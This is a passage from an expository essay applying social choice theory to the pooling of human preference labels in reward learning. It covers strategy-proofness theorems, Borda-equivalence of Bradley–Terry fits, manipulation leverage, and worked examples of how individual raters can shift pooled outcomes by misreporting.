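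With three or more alternatives, random dictatorships are the only strategy-proof lottery rules that never give any probability to an alternative when every rater prefers the same other one to it. Gibbard credits this corollary to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein. The mixture can't include duples, because a vote between x and y returns one of them even when everyone prefers some z to both. A unilateral rule in the mixture depends on only one rater's report, say Ruth's. If Ruth and all the other raters prefer x to y, y must get probability zero. The others' reports don't affect the rule, so y gets zero whenever Ruth prefers x to y. This holds for every alternative below Ruth's favourite, so the rule is her dictatorship.

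Such a rule can return a lottery that every rater likes less than one particular response. Suppose three of five raters rank the responses about the prescribed drug in the order abc and two in the order cba. Random dictatorship with equal chances returns a with probability 3/5 and c with probability 2/5. It never returns b, the answer with warnings, which every rater ranks second. If each rater values her favourite at 1, b at 0.9 and her last choice at 0, the lottery is worth 0.6 to each of the three and 0.4 to each of the two, while b for certain would be worth 0.9 to each of the five.

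If b were worth only 0.1 to each of them, all five would prefer the lottery, though their rankings would be the same. Gibbard uses a compromise of this kind to prove another corollary. Suppose there are three or more alternatives, and a strategy-proof rule never returns a lottery that every rater likes less than some other lottery, whatever values lie behind the rankings. Then the rule is an ordinary dictatorship, with the same dictator every time.

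Leaving a decision to chance is easier to accept in a chatbot than in an election, because a model that answers the same question thousands of times would give each group of raters' preferred answer in proportion to the group's size. It would still never give the answer with warnings, because no group ranks that answer first.

### Raters who ask which lottery is likelier to win

Raters might not compare lotteries by expected value. Brandt and colleagues study raters who imagine one draw from each lottery and prefer the lottery more likely to give the better alternative, no matter how much better it is. In the example above, the three abc raters would turn down the compromise even if they valued it at 0.9, because the random dictatorship gives them something better than b with probability 3/5 and something worse with probability 2/5.

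Such preferences can be inconsistent. Suppose a rater ranks a first, then b, c and d. She is indifferent between b for certain and a coin toss between a and d. She is also indifferent between that coin toss and one between b and c. Yet she prefers b for certain to the toss between b and c.

Any misreport that benefits this kind of rater also benefits a rater with suitable values under Gibbard's definition. So every rule that is strategy-proof in Gibbard's sense is also strategy-proof here, and other rules might be too. But efficiency is harder to achieve. A rule is efficient in the new sense if it never returns a lottery when another one is at least as good for every rater and better for at least one. Random dictatorship fails this test. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, three raters rank abc, one ranks bac and one ranks cab, so random dictatorship picks a with probability 3/5 and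 b and c with probability 1/5 each. The first three raters would prefer a for certain. The other two are indifferent, because the change is as likely to leave them worse off as better off.

Brandt and colleagues prove two impossibility theorems for four or more alternatives. The first is that if the number of these raters is odd and at least five, no rule that is strategy-proof for them always returns the Condorcet winner when there is one. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats each of the others in a majority vote. The second is that if there are three or more of these raters, no anonymous, neutral and efficient rule is strategy-proof for them, except possibly when there are exactly four or six.

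The proof of the first theorem compares a profile without a Condorcet winner with profiles in which one rater has changed her report and there is a Condorcet winner. To be strategy-proof, the rule must then give a, b and d a probability of one third each. By the same method, it must give a, b and c one third each in a second profile. The two profiles differ only in the report of one rater, who prefers d to c, so when the second profile is the true one, she gains by submitting her report from the first.

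With three alternatives, neither impossibility holds. For an odd number of raters, the rule that works returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise draws evenly among all three. Suppose a rater ranks abc. If voting honestly leads to the draw, she can't make a the Condorcet winner, because she already supports it in both its contests. She might make b the winner, but that is no better for her than the draw, which is as likely to give her something better than b as something worse. If b wins when she votes honestly, she can only change the result to the draw or a win for c, and neither is better for her. If c wins, she can't stop it, because she already votes against it in both its contests.

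Trained models usually have far more than three possible responses. Brandt and colleagues note that, by the first theorem, no pairwise lottery rule is strategy-proof for these raters if it always returns a unanimous favourite and gives the same lottery when every rater is replaced by the same number of copies of herself. Most reasonable ways of pooling pairwise tallies have both properties.

### Are maximal lotteries strategy-proof?

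Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the standard training method with one that imitates a maximal lottery. If a randomly chosen rater compares a draw from a maximal lottery with a draw from any other lottery, she is at least as likely to prefer the first as the second. Computing a maximal lottery requires only the pairwise tallies. The lottery is the equilibrium of a two-player game in which each player picks an alternative and the payoff is the majority margin between the two. It gives a Condorcet winner probability 1 and, in a Condorcet cycle, spreads the probability over several alternatives.

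The case for the proposal is that it respects majorities. In one example, two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Red has the highest Borda score, 7 against 6 for blue, although a majority puts blue first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues generated 2,048 comparisons from this population and trained copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, on them. After standard training, the model almost always answered "red". After Self-Play Preference Optimization, a method that approximates maximal lotteries, it almost always answered "blue". When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, the model trained with Self-Play Preference Optimization gave each colour about a third of the time, while the one with standard training settled on a single colour. The simulated people always labelled honestly, so the experiments don't test what strategic raters could do.

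Maximal lotteries are not strategy-proof. In an example from Brandt and colleagues, two raters rank abc, two rank bca and one ranks cab. The maximal lottery selects a with probability 3/5 and b and c with probability 1/5 each. If one of the bca raters reports cab instead, c's probability rises to 3/5 and a's falls to 1/5. The probability of b, her favourite, stays the same, but 2/5 has moved from a, her last choice, to c, her second. She gains under either way of comparing lotteries, whatever values she attaches to the three alternatives. Brandt and colleagues cite a finding that raters who care about which lottery is more likely to win can manipulate the rule in most profiles where some majority opposes each alternative.

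They say the rule does have a much weaker guarantee. If either a rater's honest report or her lie makes a single alternative certain to win, then, under a mild condition on how the rule breaks ties, the lie is never more likely to give her a better result than a worse one. So when a Condorcet winner exists, no rater can lie to replace it with a lottery that is more likely to give her something better than something worse.

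This guarantee doesn't cover raters who care about expected value. When Ruth, Sam and Tess report honestly (abc, bac and cba), b is the Condorcet winner and gets probability 1. If Ruth reports acb instead, c beats b, b beats a and a beats c, each by two to one, and the maximal lottery gives each response a third. Ruth is as likely to do better as to do worse, so the guarantee holds. But if she values a at 1, b at 0.2 and c at 0, her lie raises her expected value from 0.2 to 0.4, which makes it a profitable misreport by the expected-reward standard of Kleine Buening and colleagues.

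### Sets of winners

When a rule returns a set of winners, a rater has to judge the set without knowing which member the developer will use. The economist John Duggan and the political scientist Thomas Schwartz considered two extremes, an optimistic rater who judges a set by the member she likes best and a pessimistic rater who judges it by the member she likes least.

Plurality without tie-breaking is not strategy-proof for either pessimists or optimists. If Tess is a pessimist, she still benefits from her earlier lie, because the honest three-way tie is as bad for her as a winning alone, and reporting bca instead of cba makes b the only winner. For an optimist, suppose two raters rank b first, one ranks a first and a fourth ranks cab. If all four are honest, b wins alone. If the fourth rater votes for a instead, a and b tie, and she can hope for a, which she prefers to b.

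The Duggan–Schwartz theorem covers rules for three or more alternatives under which each alternative is the only winner for some profile. If neither an optimistic nor a pessimistic rater can ever gain by lying, there is a rater whose favourite is always among the winners. This rater is a weak dictator in Pini and colleagues' sense. If the rule is also anonymous, every rater's favourite is always among the winners.

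A rule that returns all the raters' favourites, and nothing else, resists manipulation by both optimists and pessimists. An optimist already has her favourite in the set. A pessimist can't remove the other raters' favourites, which are the responses she fears. But with Ruth, Sam and Tess, the rule returns all three responses, so it doesn't narrow the choice.

Somebody must eventually choose from the set, and Gibbard argued that studying manipulation under ties makes no sense without considering how the ties are broken. Suppose the developer draws from the set of favourites, giving each response an equal chance. Ruth ranks abc, Sam also ranks a first, and Tess ranks c first. If all three are honest, a and c each have a 1/2 chance. If Ruth puts b first instead, a stays in the set because Sam ranks it first, and each of the three responses has a 1/3 chance. If Ruth values a, b and c at 1, 0.9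 and 0, this raises her expected value from 0.5 to about 0.63. She can therefore manipulate the lottery, even though optimists and pessimists could not manipulate the set rule it is built on.

### Rankings

*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026) shows that strategy-proof rules are mostly no easier to find when the output is a ranking rather than a single winner, even though a ranking contains more information.

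The Kemeny distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of alternatives they order differently. In Lederer's model, a rater prefers the output ranking with the smaller Kemeny distance from her true ranking. If Ruth ranks abc, she prefers bac, which reverses one pair, to cab, which reverses two. A rule is strategy-proof if no rater can bring the output closer to her true ranking by misreporting it. It is unanimous if it places x above y whenever every rater does.

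The theorem states that no anonymous and unanimous rule is strategy-proof in two cases:

- there are five or more alternatives and an even number of raters;
- there are four alternatives and the number of raters is a multiple of four.

The Kemeny rule returns the ranking with the smallest total distance to all the raters' rankings, and a rater can sometimes bring the result closer to her own ranking by lying. In Lederer's example, five raters rank abcd, cdab, dbac, bcda and adcb, and the rule returns dabc, which disagrees with the fourth rater on four pairs. If she reports cbda instead of bcda, the rule returns cdab, which disagrees with her true ranking on only three. She gains c over d and c over a but loses b over c. Under the Kemeny rule, no rater can gain pairs by lying without also losing at least one.

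The impossibility is weaker than the one for single winners in two respects. It doesn't hold for three alternatives, where the Kemeny rule is strategy-proof if it breaks ties suitably. It also requires anonymity rather than just non-dictatorship, since Athanasoglou and co-authors found rules in 2025 that are unanimous, strategy-proof and non-dictatorial but don't treat all raters alike.

Lederer proved the theorem with a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be true. With two raters and five alternatives, there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 profiles, and a rule assigns one of 120 rankings to each. The formula has a true-or-false variable for each statement of the form "this profile gets this ranking". It treats profiles as the same if they differ only in who submitted which ranking, which builds in anonymity. It also omits every ranking that contradicts a unanimous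 preference. Its clauses require each profile to get exactly one ranking, and they forbid every pair of assignments that would let a rater get a ranking closer to her own by lying.

The finished formula has 227,880 variables and more than 59 million clauses, and the solver showed in less than a minute that the clauses can't all be true together. A second run settled the case of four raters and four alternatives.

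Two arguments extend these results to more alternatives and more raters. If a suitable rule existed for six alternatives, we could build a rule for five by adding a sixth at the bottom of everyone's ranking and deleting it from the output. If a suitable rule existed for six raters, we could build a rule for two by counting each of them three times. If a rater could gain by lying under the smaller rule, a rater could also gain by lying under the larger one. With three copies of a rater, at least one copy would gain as they switched to the lie one after another.

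The proof is hard for people to check because the shortest readable version of the two-rater case takes more than 20 pages and applies strategy-proofness over 3,000 times. Manuel Eberl and Lederer therefore verified the whole theorem, including the extension to larger numbers, in Isabelle, a program that checks each logical step of a proof.

The paper's abstract states the result for four or more alternatives without the theorem's restriction on the number of raters, but the solver found rules that meet all the conditions with four alternatives and three or five raters. The theorem doesn't cover four alternatives with six or ten raters, or five or more alternatives with an odd number of raters. When the number of raters is odd and at least three, the impossibility does hold if the rule must also place x above y whenever all raters but one do, which is a mild demand in a large group.

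Suppose a rule must return the majority's ranking whenever the majority votes on all pairs of alternatives form a consistent ranking. Lederer proves by hand that no such rule is strategy-proof with four or more alternatives and an odd number of raters from nine upwards. Computer proofs show the same for four alternatives and any number of raters from three upwards. A reward model fitted to majority labels is such a rule if it reproduces all the labels whenever they form a consistent ranking.

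Lederer also measures how much a rater can gain by lying, using the largest factor by which a lie can multiply the number of pairs on which the output agrees with the rater's true ranking. This factor has no limit for rules that rank alternatives by points for each position, such as Borda's, because a rater who agrees with the output on no pair can sometimes gain by lying. With ten alternatives, the factor is between 35 and 45 for the Kemeny rule and 8 for a rule that sorts alternatives by the worst position any rater gives them.

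All these results assume that every pair counts equally, but a rater may care little about the bottom of a reward model's ranking, because a policy trained hard for high reward will mostly produce responses from the top. If she cares only about the top response, the problem is again to choose a single winner, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. Lederer leaves open whether some weighting between these extremes would allow an attractive strategy-proof rule.

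## How a single rater can shift a pooled reward model

The impossibility theorems guarantee that some rater can gain from some false report, but they don't identify the report. Such a report is easier to find for a pooled reward model because, under idealised conditions, the fitted rewards rank responses by Borda score, so a rater can work out which labels move the scores.

### Why the fitted rewards follow the Borda scores

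Suppose k raters each compare every pair of m responses once, and the reward model can assign any reward to any response. Let n(x, y) be the number of raters who prefer x to y, and let σ(t) be the Bradley–Terry probability that a response is preferred to one whose reward is lower by t. The fitted rewards r minimise the sum of −n(x, y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)) over all ordered pairs (x, y).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. For response x this gives

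Σ k · σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ n(x, y),

where both sums run over every response y other than x. The left side is the number of comparisons that the fitted model predicts x will win. The right side is the number that x did win, which is its Borda score. Predicted wins therefore equal observed wins for every response.

Adding k/2 to both sides is equivalent to including k comparisons of x with itself, half of which x wins. The left side is then k times the sum of σ(r(x) − r(z)) over all responses z, including x. This is the same increasing function of r(x) for every response x, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

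For Ruth (abc), Sam (bac) and Tess (cba), the Borda scores are 4 for b, 3 for a and 2 for c. The fitted rewards are about 0.47, 0 and −0.47, respectively. These rewards give b a 61.5% chance of beating a and a 71.8% chance of beating c, but two thirds of the raters preferred b in each case. Both predictions are wrong, but over three raters they add up to b's actual 4 wins.

If a response loses all its comparisons, lowering its reward always improves the fit slightly, so the minimum does not exist. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) therefore adds a small penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards. This adds λ · r(x) to the left side of the equation. That side still increases with r(x), so the order stays the same.

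The equation between predicted and observed wins is much older than language models. Halpern and colleagues trace it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and note that Bradley and Terry, among others, rediscovered it. These early versions assumed that one set of true rewards generated all the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to raters who disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, and prove that the fit combines the hidden contexts by Borda count. They also concluded that raters have an incentive to misreport. Maura-Rivero and colleagues restated the theorem in 2025, and Halpern and colleagues proved it in 2026 for comparisons drawn from any distribution over responses.

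### Two false labels out of thirty

Two raters rank four responses abcd, and three rank them bacd. Each rater labels all six pairs, which makes 30 labels. One of the abcd raters then reports acdb instead. This reverses her labels on b against c and b against d, and leaves her other four unchanged.

| Response | Borda score, honest labels | Borda score after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| a | 12 | 12 |
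| b | 13 | 11 |
| c | 5 | 6 |
| d | 0 | 1 |

Her favourite, a, now wins, although three of the five raters prefer b to a and nobody changed a label on that pair. Her honest labels already favoured a in every comparison, so she could only help it by taking wins away from b, as in Nisarg Shah's example. Voting theorists call this tactic burying. If she had reversed only b against c, a and b would have tied at 12.

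With honest labels and a very small penalty λ, b's reward is about 0.41 higher than a's. After the lie, a's reward is about 0.30 higher than b's, which corresponds to a 57% chance that a rater prefers a, although only 40% of the raters do. If the starting model produced both responses equally often, strong training towards high reward (β = 20) would make b over 3,000 times as likely as a with honest labels, and a about 400 times as likely as b after the lie.

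A single rater's power grows with the number of weak responses. Suppose all raters rank a and b in the top two places, above j weaker responses. The Borda lead of b over a is the number of raters who prefer b minus the number who prefer a. A rater who moves b from second place to last takes j points from it, so she can overturn any majority lead smaller than j. With 20 weak responses, she can overturn a lead of 19 raters.

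If all the raters use this tactic, they can all end up with a worse result. Suppose both abcd raters report acdb and all three bacd raters report bcda. Response c then wins with 10 points, against 9 for b, 6 for a and 5 for d, although every rater prefers both a and b to c. Borda's rule is Pareto-optimal for the rankings that raters report, but when those reports are false, it can pick a response that every rater likes less than another.

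Taking the majority label on each pair before fitting would keep this particular lie from working, because response b would still beat a by three to two, and c and d by four to one. Halpern and colleagues point out that this step turns the method into Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. A rater can still sometimes gain by misreporting under Copeland's rule, because it is onto and non-dictatorial.

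The rater who buried b had to know that a and b were close rivals, though she did not need the others' full rankings.

### Unequal comparisons and linear rewards

The equivalence with Borda requires every pair to appear equally often, but in practice the developer chooses which responses raters see. If the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from some distribution, the fitted rewards follow a weighted Borda score. Halpern and colleagues define a response's weighted Borda score as the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random draw from the same distribution.

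The distribution from which responses are drawn affects what a rater can achieve by lying. In the four-response example, burying b works only if c and d together make up more than a third of the draws. If the developer mostly compares the strongest responses, the direct comparison of a and b counts for more and the rater has fewer useful labels to falsify. Near-duplicates have the opposite effect. Halpern and colleagues note that a language model may produce many paraphrases of one answer, and that standard reward learning is sensitive to their number. Ten paraphrases of c, for example, would give the rater ten responses to place above b.

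If the number of comparisons varies from pair to pair in some other way, each response's predicted wins still equal its observed wins, but each response faces a different mix of opponents. A response that wins often against weak opponents may then rightly get a lower reward than one that wins less often against strong opponents, so total wins alone no longer determine how the rewards rank the responses.

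The other condition, that each response can have its own reward, does not hold when all rewards depend on shared parameters. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when rewards are linear, meaning weighted sums of known features, the fitted reward can contradict a unanimous preference. The paper also proves that this reward can fail to reproduce the majority's ranking when the majority votes are consistent and some choice of weights would reproduce them. Both failures can occur even when raters compare every pair equally often.

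A small example using three of the feature vectors in their proof shows how pooling can fail to preserve a preference that every rater shares. Each response has a score for detail and a score for courtesy. Response a scores (2, 1), b scores (1, 1) and c scores (0, 0). The dataset also contains six nearly identical versions of a and a version of c with slightly more courtesy. Three quarters of the raters like detail and one quarter dislike it, but all of them slightly like courtesy, so they all prefer the more courteous version of c to the original.

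Three quarters of the raters prefer a to b, and three quarters prefer a to c. A lead of ln 3, about 1.10, would match each proportion. If w₁ is the weight on detail and w₂ the weight on courtesy, a's lead over b is w₁ and its lead over c is 2w₁ + w₂. Both leads can equal 1.10 only if w₂ is −1.10. The comparisons between b and c pull w₂ upwards, but there are few because a has six versions. The best fit has w₁ ≈ 0.84 and w₂ ≈ −0.45. The reward model therefore penalises courtesy and ranks the plain version of c above the version that every rater prefers.

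Taking a majority vote on each pair first doesn't solve this problem. Ge and colleagues prove that every rule that returns a linear reward and uses only the majority's choice on each pair sometimes violates Pareto-optimality. They construct a linear rule that is Pareto-optimal and follows consistent majorities, but don't claim it is strategy-proof.

Borda scores don't reliably predict the effect of a lie when the reward model is linear or neural, because a false label about one pair may change the reward of a response that the rater never saw.

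### How many honest votes a lie is worth

Under every reasonable rule, a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting her preferences, so it helps to know how powerful such lies are. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) compares a rater who lies with one who finds like-minded people to vote honestly alongside her. A rule's manipulation leverage is the smallest number of added honest copies of her vote such that this number, or any larger one, always gives her a result at least as good as her best lie would. A strategy-proof rule has a leverage of 0 if adding honest copies of a rater's vote never gives her a worse result.

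For Borda's rule with m alternatives, the leverage is m − 2. Suppose a rater prefers x to y. Her honest ballot gives x at least one point more than y, and no ballot can give x more than m − 1 points more. Lying can therefore improve x's score relative to y's by at most m − 2 points, while each extra copy of her honest ballot improves it by at least one. Apart from a complication with ties, m − 2 extra copies help her at least as much as any lie.

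The four-response example reaches this limit. One extra honest abcd vote would tie a and b at 15 points, and a second would put a ahead 18 to 17. If ties go to b, the rater may therefore need two extra honest votes to get the same result as her lie.

Berker and colleagues give these values for other rules, some of them under mild conditions on the numbers of raters and alternatives:

| Rule | How it chooses | Manipulation leverage |
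|---|---|---|
| Borda | most pairwise wins over all rankings | m − 2 |
| Plurality | most first places | (k − 1)/2, rounded up |
| Instant runoff | repeatedly eliminates the alternative with fewest first places | k − 1 |
| Black | the Condorcet winner, or the Borda winner if there is none | k − 1 |
| Maximin | the alternative whose worst pairwise tally is highest | about k(m − 2)/(m − 1) |
| Any neutral rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair, such as Copeland's | varies | at least k − 2 |
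| Any points rule that gives first and second place equal points | most points | unlimited |

With 4 responses and 101 raters, a lie is worth at most 2 honest votes under Borda, but up to 50 under plurality and 100 under instant runoff. Under instant runoff, adding copies of a rater's honest vote can also hurt her. In one example with 27 raters, a few copies improve her result, more copies give her the worst possible result, and only a much larger number secures a good one.

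Under a points rule that gives first and second place the same points, adding copies of a rater's honest ranking may never help that rater. If every rater ranks a first and b second, the two tie no matter how many honest votes are added. A single rater can break the tie in favor of a by moving b to last place.

Berker and colleagues also prove that no anonymous and onto rule has leverage below m − 2 for every number of raters. By this measure, the rule that standard reward learning imitates is the best available when there are many raters and few alternatives.

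Preference data often have few raters and many responses per prompt. If five raters rank 50 responses to one prompt, the leverage is 48 under Borda and only 2 under plurality. Leverage is the number of honest votes that would have the same effect as one rater's lie in the worst case. It doesn't account for how many raters dislike the result.

### When each rater has her own reward function

Under a pooled Bradley–Terry fit, a rater who feels strongly about a response can give it at most one win per comparison. Some newer methods estimate a separate reward function for each rater and then combine them. This preserves information about how strong each rater's preferences are, but it also lets raters lie about that strength. Kleine Buening and colleagues give numerical counterexamples for two such methods. The counterexamples assume enough varied data to recover every reported reward function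 exactly, and they omit the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Pessimistic Social Welfare chooses the policy with the highest average reward, using cautious estimates where data are scarce. Suppose response a has features (1/2, 1/2) and response b has features (3/4, 0). Ruth cares only about the first feature, so her true weights are (1, 0). Sam cares only about the second, so his are (0, 1). Response a is worth 1/2 to each of them, while b is worth 3/4 to Ruth and nothing to Sam. The method therefore chooses a, which has an average reward of 1/2, over b, which has an average of 3/8.

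Ruth can instead label as if her weights were (1, −1), pretending to dislike the feature that Sam likes. Her reported reward falls to 0 for a and stays at 3/4 for b. The totals are now 1/2 for a and 3/4 for b, so the method chooses b. Ruth's true reward rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and Sam's falls from 1/2 to 0. Letting the policy randomise makes no difference here, because a mixture of two responses can't have a higher average reward than the better of the two.

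MaxMin-RLHF chooses the policy under which the worst-off rater does best. Ruth's true weights and the two responses are the same as before, but Sam's weights are now (1/2, 1/2). Response a is worth 1/2 to both raters, while b is worth 3/4 to Ruth and 3/8 to Sam. With honest reports the method chooses a, because the worst-off rater gets 1/2 instead of 3/8. If Ruth again reports (1, −1), she appears to get 0 from a. The worst-off rater then seems to do better under b, so the method chooses b, and Ruth's true reward again rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

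This calculation assumes that the policy always returns a or always returns b. A policy that returns b with probability q, and a otherwise, appears to give Ruth 3q/4 and gives Sam 1/2 − q/8. The smaller of these is highest when they are equal, at q = 4/7. Ruth's true reward is then 1/2 + q/4 = 9/14, or about 0.64. With honest reports, a randomising policy would still always choose a, because any chance of b makes Sam worse off. Ruth therefore still benefits from lying, but she gains only 0.14 instead of 0.25.

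Ruth can recover the full gain with a more moderate lie. If she reports (0.4, −0.4), she appears to get 0 from a and 0.3 from b. Sam gets at least 3/8 from any mixture, so Ruth always appears worst off, and the method chooses b for certain. Her true reward is again 3/4. Under a rule that favors the worst-off rater, a rater gains by appearing to get little, so Ruth does better by understating her reward from b than by exaggerating it.

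### How one rater can remove almost all the welfare

In these examples the lie harms the other rater somewhat, but the harm can be far greater. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for Pessimistic Social Welfare by constructing an example. The following version has eleven raters, and no rater's weight vector may be longer than 10.

- Ten raters put a weight of 1 on the first feature and ignore the rest. Ruth puts a weight of 1 on the second feature and ignores the rest.
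- Response a has 0.9999 of the first feature and nothing else, so it is worth about 1 to each of the ten and nothing to Ruth.
- Response b has 0.01 of the second feature and 0.99995 of the third. It is worth 0.01 to Ruth and nothing to the others, because nobody cares about the third feature.

With honest reports, a wins by a total reward of 9.999 to 0.01. Ruth then labels as if she put a weight of 10 on the third feature and none on the others. Her reported reward for b is 9.9995, which just exceeds the total for a. The method therefore chooses b, which gains Ruth 0.01 but reduces the raters' true total reward by 99.9%, from 9.999 to 0.01.

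Making the second feature of b even smaller can bring the remaining share arbitrarily close to zero. The published bound on the absolute loss needs a correction because Kleine Buening and colleagues define welfare as the average reward but add up the rewards in this proof. Dividing by the number of raters makes the absolute loss smaller but leaves the fraction lost unchanged. In the example, the average reward falls from about 0.91 to 0.001.

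The construction also depends on the honest raters having mild preferences. Each of the ten uses only a tenth of the permitted length, so one rater who uses all of it can match the ten combined. If all ten had weights of 10, response a would total about 100, and Ruth's lie would fail.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater exaggerates a preference by labelling more consistently. A rater who claims that one response is worth 10 more than another prefers it in 99.995% of comparisons, compared with 73% for a difference of 1. To carry out her lie, Ruth would almost always choose the response with more of the third feature. A developer who looked only for erratic labels would think she was the most reliable rater in the group.

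### Exaggeration on rating scales

Exaggerating is even easier when raters score responses instead of comparing them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example with a scale from 0 to 10. One rater thinks a response deserves a 3, and two others give it a 6. The average is 5 if the first rater answers honestly, but she can bring it down to 4, closer to her true score, by giving the response a 0.

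Training on scores can create this incentive to exaggerate even without an explicit averaging step. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when raters differ, least-squares regression on their utilities converges to the average utility. Every exaggerated score would therefore shift a reward model fitted to scores this way.

Asking for probabilities leads to the same problem. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) notes that raters who report their preferences as a probability distribution over answers may misreport to pull the pooled distribution towards their own. Suppose one rater wants the model to give answer A 60% of the time, two others want 30%, and the developer averages the reports. Honest reports average 40%. If the first rater reports 100% instead, the average rises to about 53%.

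This tactic doesn't work with the median. In the example with scores of 3, 6 and 6, the median is 6 whether the first rater reports 3 or 0. More generally, a rater whose only aim is to bring the median closer to her own score can't gain by misreporting. If her score is below the median, reporting a lower one changes nothing, and reporting a higher one can only move the median further away.

This guarantee disappears when the scores decide which response wins. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tess score response a at 9, 6 and 5, and response b at 7, 8 and 5. The medians are 6 for a and 7 for b, so b wins. Ruth prefers a, and if she lowers her score for b to 0, b's median drops to 5 and a wins. The lie moves b's median further from the score she believes is right, but she now cares about which response wins, not the score itself. It works even with only two responses, where a plain majority vote would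 be strategy-proof. The median-based training method of Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore needs further assumptions about the available policies.

### How to search for a profitable misreport

These examples suggest a way to test any pooling method, on a simulator or on real data.

1. Treat the whole method, from labels to final policy, as one function. Fix the tie-breaking rule and the random seeds, so that two runs differ only because of the labels.
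2. Decide what each rater truly wants. In a simulator, assign her a reward function and generate honest labels from it. In a real dataset, treat her recorded labels as honest.
3. Change one rater's labels, keep everyone else's, and run the method again. Judge both results by her true preferences.
4. Try all her possible reports if there are few of them. Otherwise, start with the lies described above: put the strongest rival last, claim to care about an irrelevant feature, understate rewards, or push scores to the ends of the scale. Then improve the best ones by small changes.
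5. Repeat this for many raters and profiles. Record the largest gain, how many raters can gain, and what the lie costs the others.

In the four-response example, the rater whose true ranking is *abcd* could submit 23 false ones. Two of them, *acdb* and *adcb*, make *a* the sole winner. Four more produce a tie between *a* and *b*, which helps her if ties go to *a*.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* defines "regret" as the most a participant could gain by misreporting while the others' reports stay fixed. A search that finds no profitable misreport proves little unless it covered every report and every profile. The review warns that weak searches underestimate regret, so a mechanism can look safe in training but fail against a stronger search. It recommends longer searches from several starting points.

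Random labels can cause the opposite error. An honest Bradley–Terry rater would give different labels on another day, and if the tester tries hundreds of lies, one will seem to help by luck. The tester should average each result over many draws of the labels, then check the best lie on new draws. Retraining a language model for each candidate lie would take too much compute, but the tester can make a shortlist with Borda scores or a small reward model, then confirm it with the full method.

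A search of this kind finds opportunities to lie, but testing whether real raters take them requires comparing people who have a stake in the result with people who don't. *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (2019) describes such a test for ratings of colleagues on a scale from 0 to 10. The test compares peers, who have the same rank as the person they rate, with raters of other ranks. It measures how much higher each group rates colleagues who have met the objective requirements for promotion. Without manipulation, this premium should be the same in both groups. If peers give a smaller premium, they may be holding back their competitors.

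A developer could compare raters with and without a stake in a topic in the same way, and check whether those with a stake mark down a response mainly when it is the closest rival to their favourite. A general difference between the groups would be weaker evidence of strategic rating, because people with a stake may honestly disagree with everyone else about the topic.

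## Raters who know only how the others split on each pair

Under a strategy-proof rule, no rater can gain by lying, whatever the others report, so the rule must hold even for a rater who knows every other ranking. Three colleagues who discuss the responses for an hour may know each other's full rankings, but hundreds of raters who never meet won't. If a lie helps only a rater who knows all the other rankings, a developer might reasonably accept the risk.

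The political scientist Hannu Nurmi similarly argued in 1987 that voting rules differ in how much a voter must know before lying is worthwhile, so the mere fact that they can all be manipulated matters little in practice. Gori made this idea precise for a rater who knows the others' pairwise tallies but not the rankings behind them. In Gori's view, people can learn the tallies more easily than whole rankings, for instance from a debate. Preference data often come as tallies too, such as when a developer publishes how often each response beat each other response.

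### What the tallies leave open

Three alternatives have six possible rankings, which form three opposite pairs: abc and cba, bca and acb, cab and bac. Two raters with opposite rankings cancel out on every comparison, so the tallies are the same whichever opposite pair they hold. The tallies determine everything else about the rankings except which rater holds which.

To see this, let M(x, y) be the number of raters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x, and let n(abc) be the number who hold the ranking abc. Then

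M(a, b) + M(b, c) = 2 · (n(abc) − n(cba)).

A rater who holds abc adds 1 to both margins, and one who holds cba subtracts 1 from both. Each of the other four rankings adds 1 to one margin and subtracts 1 from the other, so it doesn't change their sum. Similar equations give the differences for the other two pairs of opposite rankings. If no two raters hold opposite rankings, at least one of the two counts in each difference is zero, so the tallies determine how many raters hold each ranking. Gori proves this by going through the possible cases.

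With four alternatives, the tallies determine less about the individual rankings. Two raters who report abcd and badc produce the same tallies as two who report abdc and bacd, although in neither case is one ranking the reverse of the other.

### Lies that carry no risk

Suppose Ruth knows the others' tallies. In Gori's model, she lies only if the lie would give her a result at least as good as the truth would in every profile of the others that fits the tallies, and a better result in at least one such profile. A rule is WMG-strategy-proof if no rater has such a lie, whatever her ranking and the tallies.

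Let F be the rule, q Ruth's true ranking, q′ a false one, and p the list of the others' rankings. If she prefers F(q′, p) to F(q, p), there must be another list p′ with the same tallies as p for which she prefers F(q, p′) to F(q′, p′). Any lie that could help her could therefore also hurt her, and she can't tell from the tallies which it would do.

*Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) defines a weighted majority graph (WMG) as a graph with one vertex for each alternative and an arrow from x to y labeled with the margin M(x, y). If the number of raters is known, the margins and the tallies contain the same information.

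Gori's 2019 draft used the name PC-strategy-proofness, where PC stands for pairwise comparison, and the version published in 2021 uses the new name. The old name can confuse readers because Brandt and colleagues use it for their condition on lottery rules, which doesn't limit what a rater knows about the others.

*Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori, 2025) restates the general model behind Gori's condition. In this model, a rater's information is a set of profiles that she knows includes the true one. If the set always contains only the true profile, the condition becomes ordinary strategy-proofness. For WMG-strategy-proofness, the set contains all profiles with the same tallies as the true one. The set can also be larger, as when a rater knows only which alternative would win.

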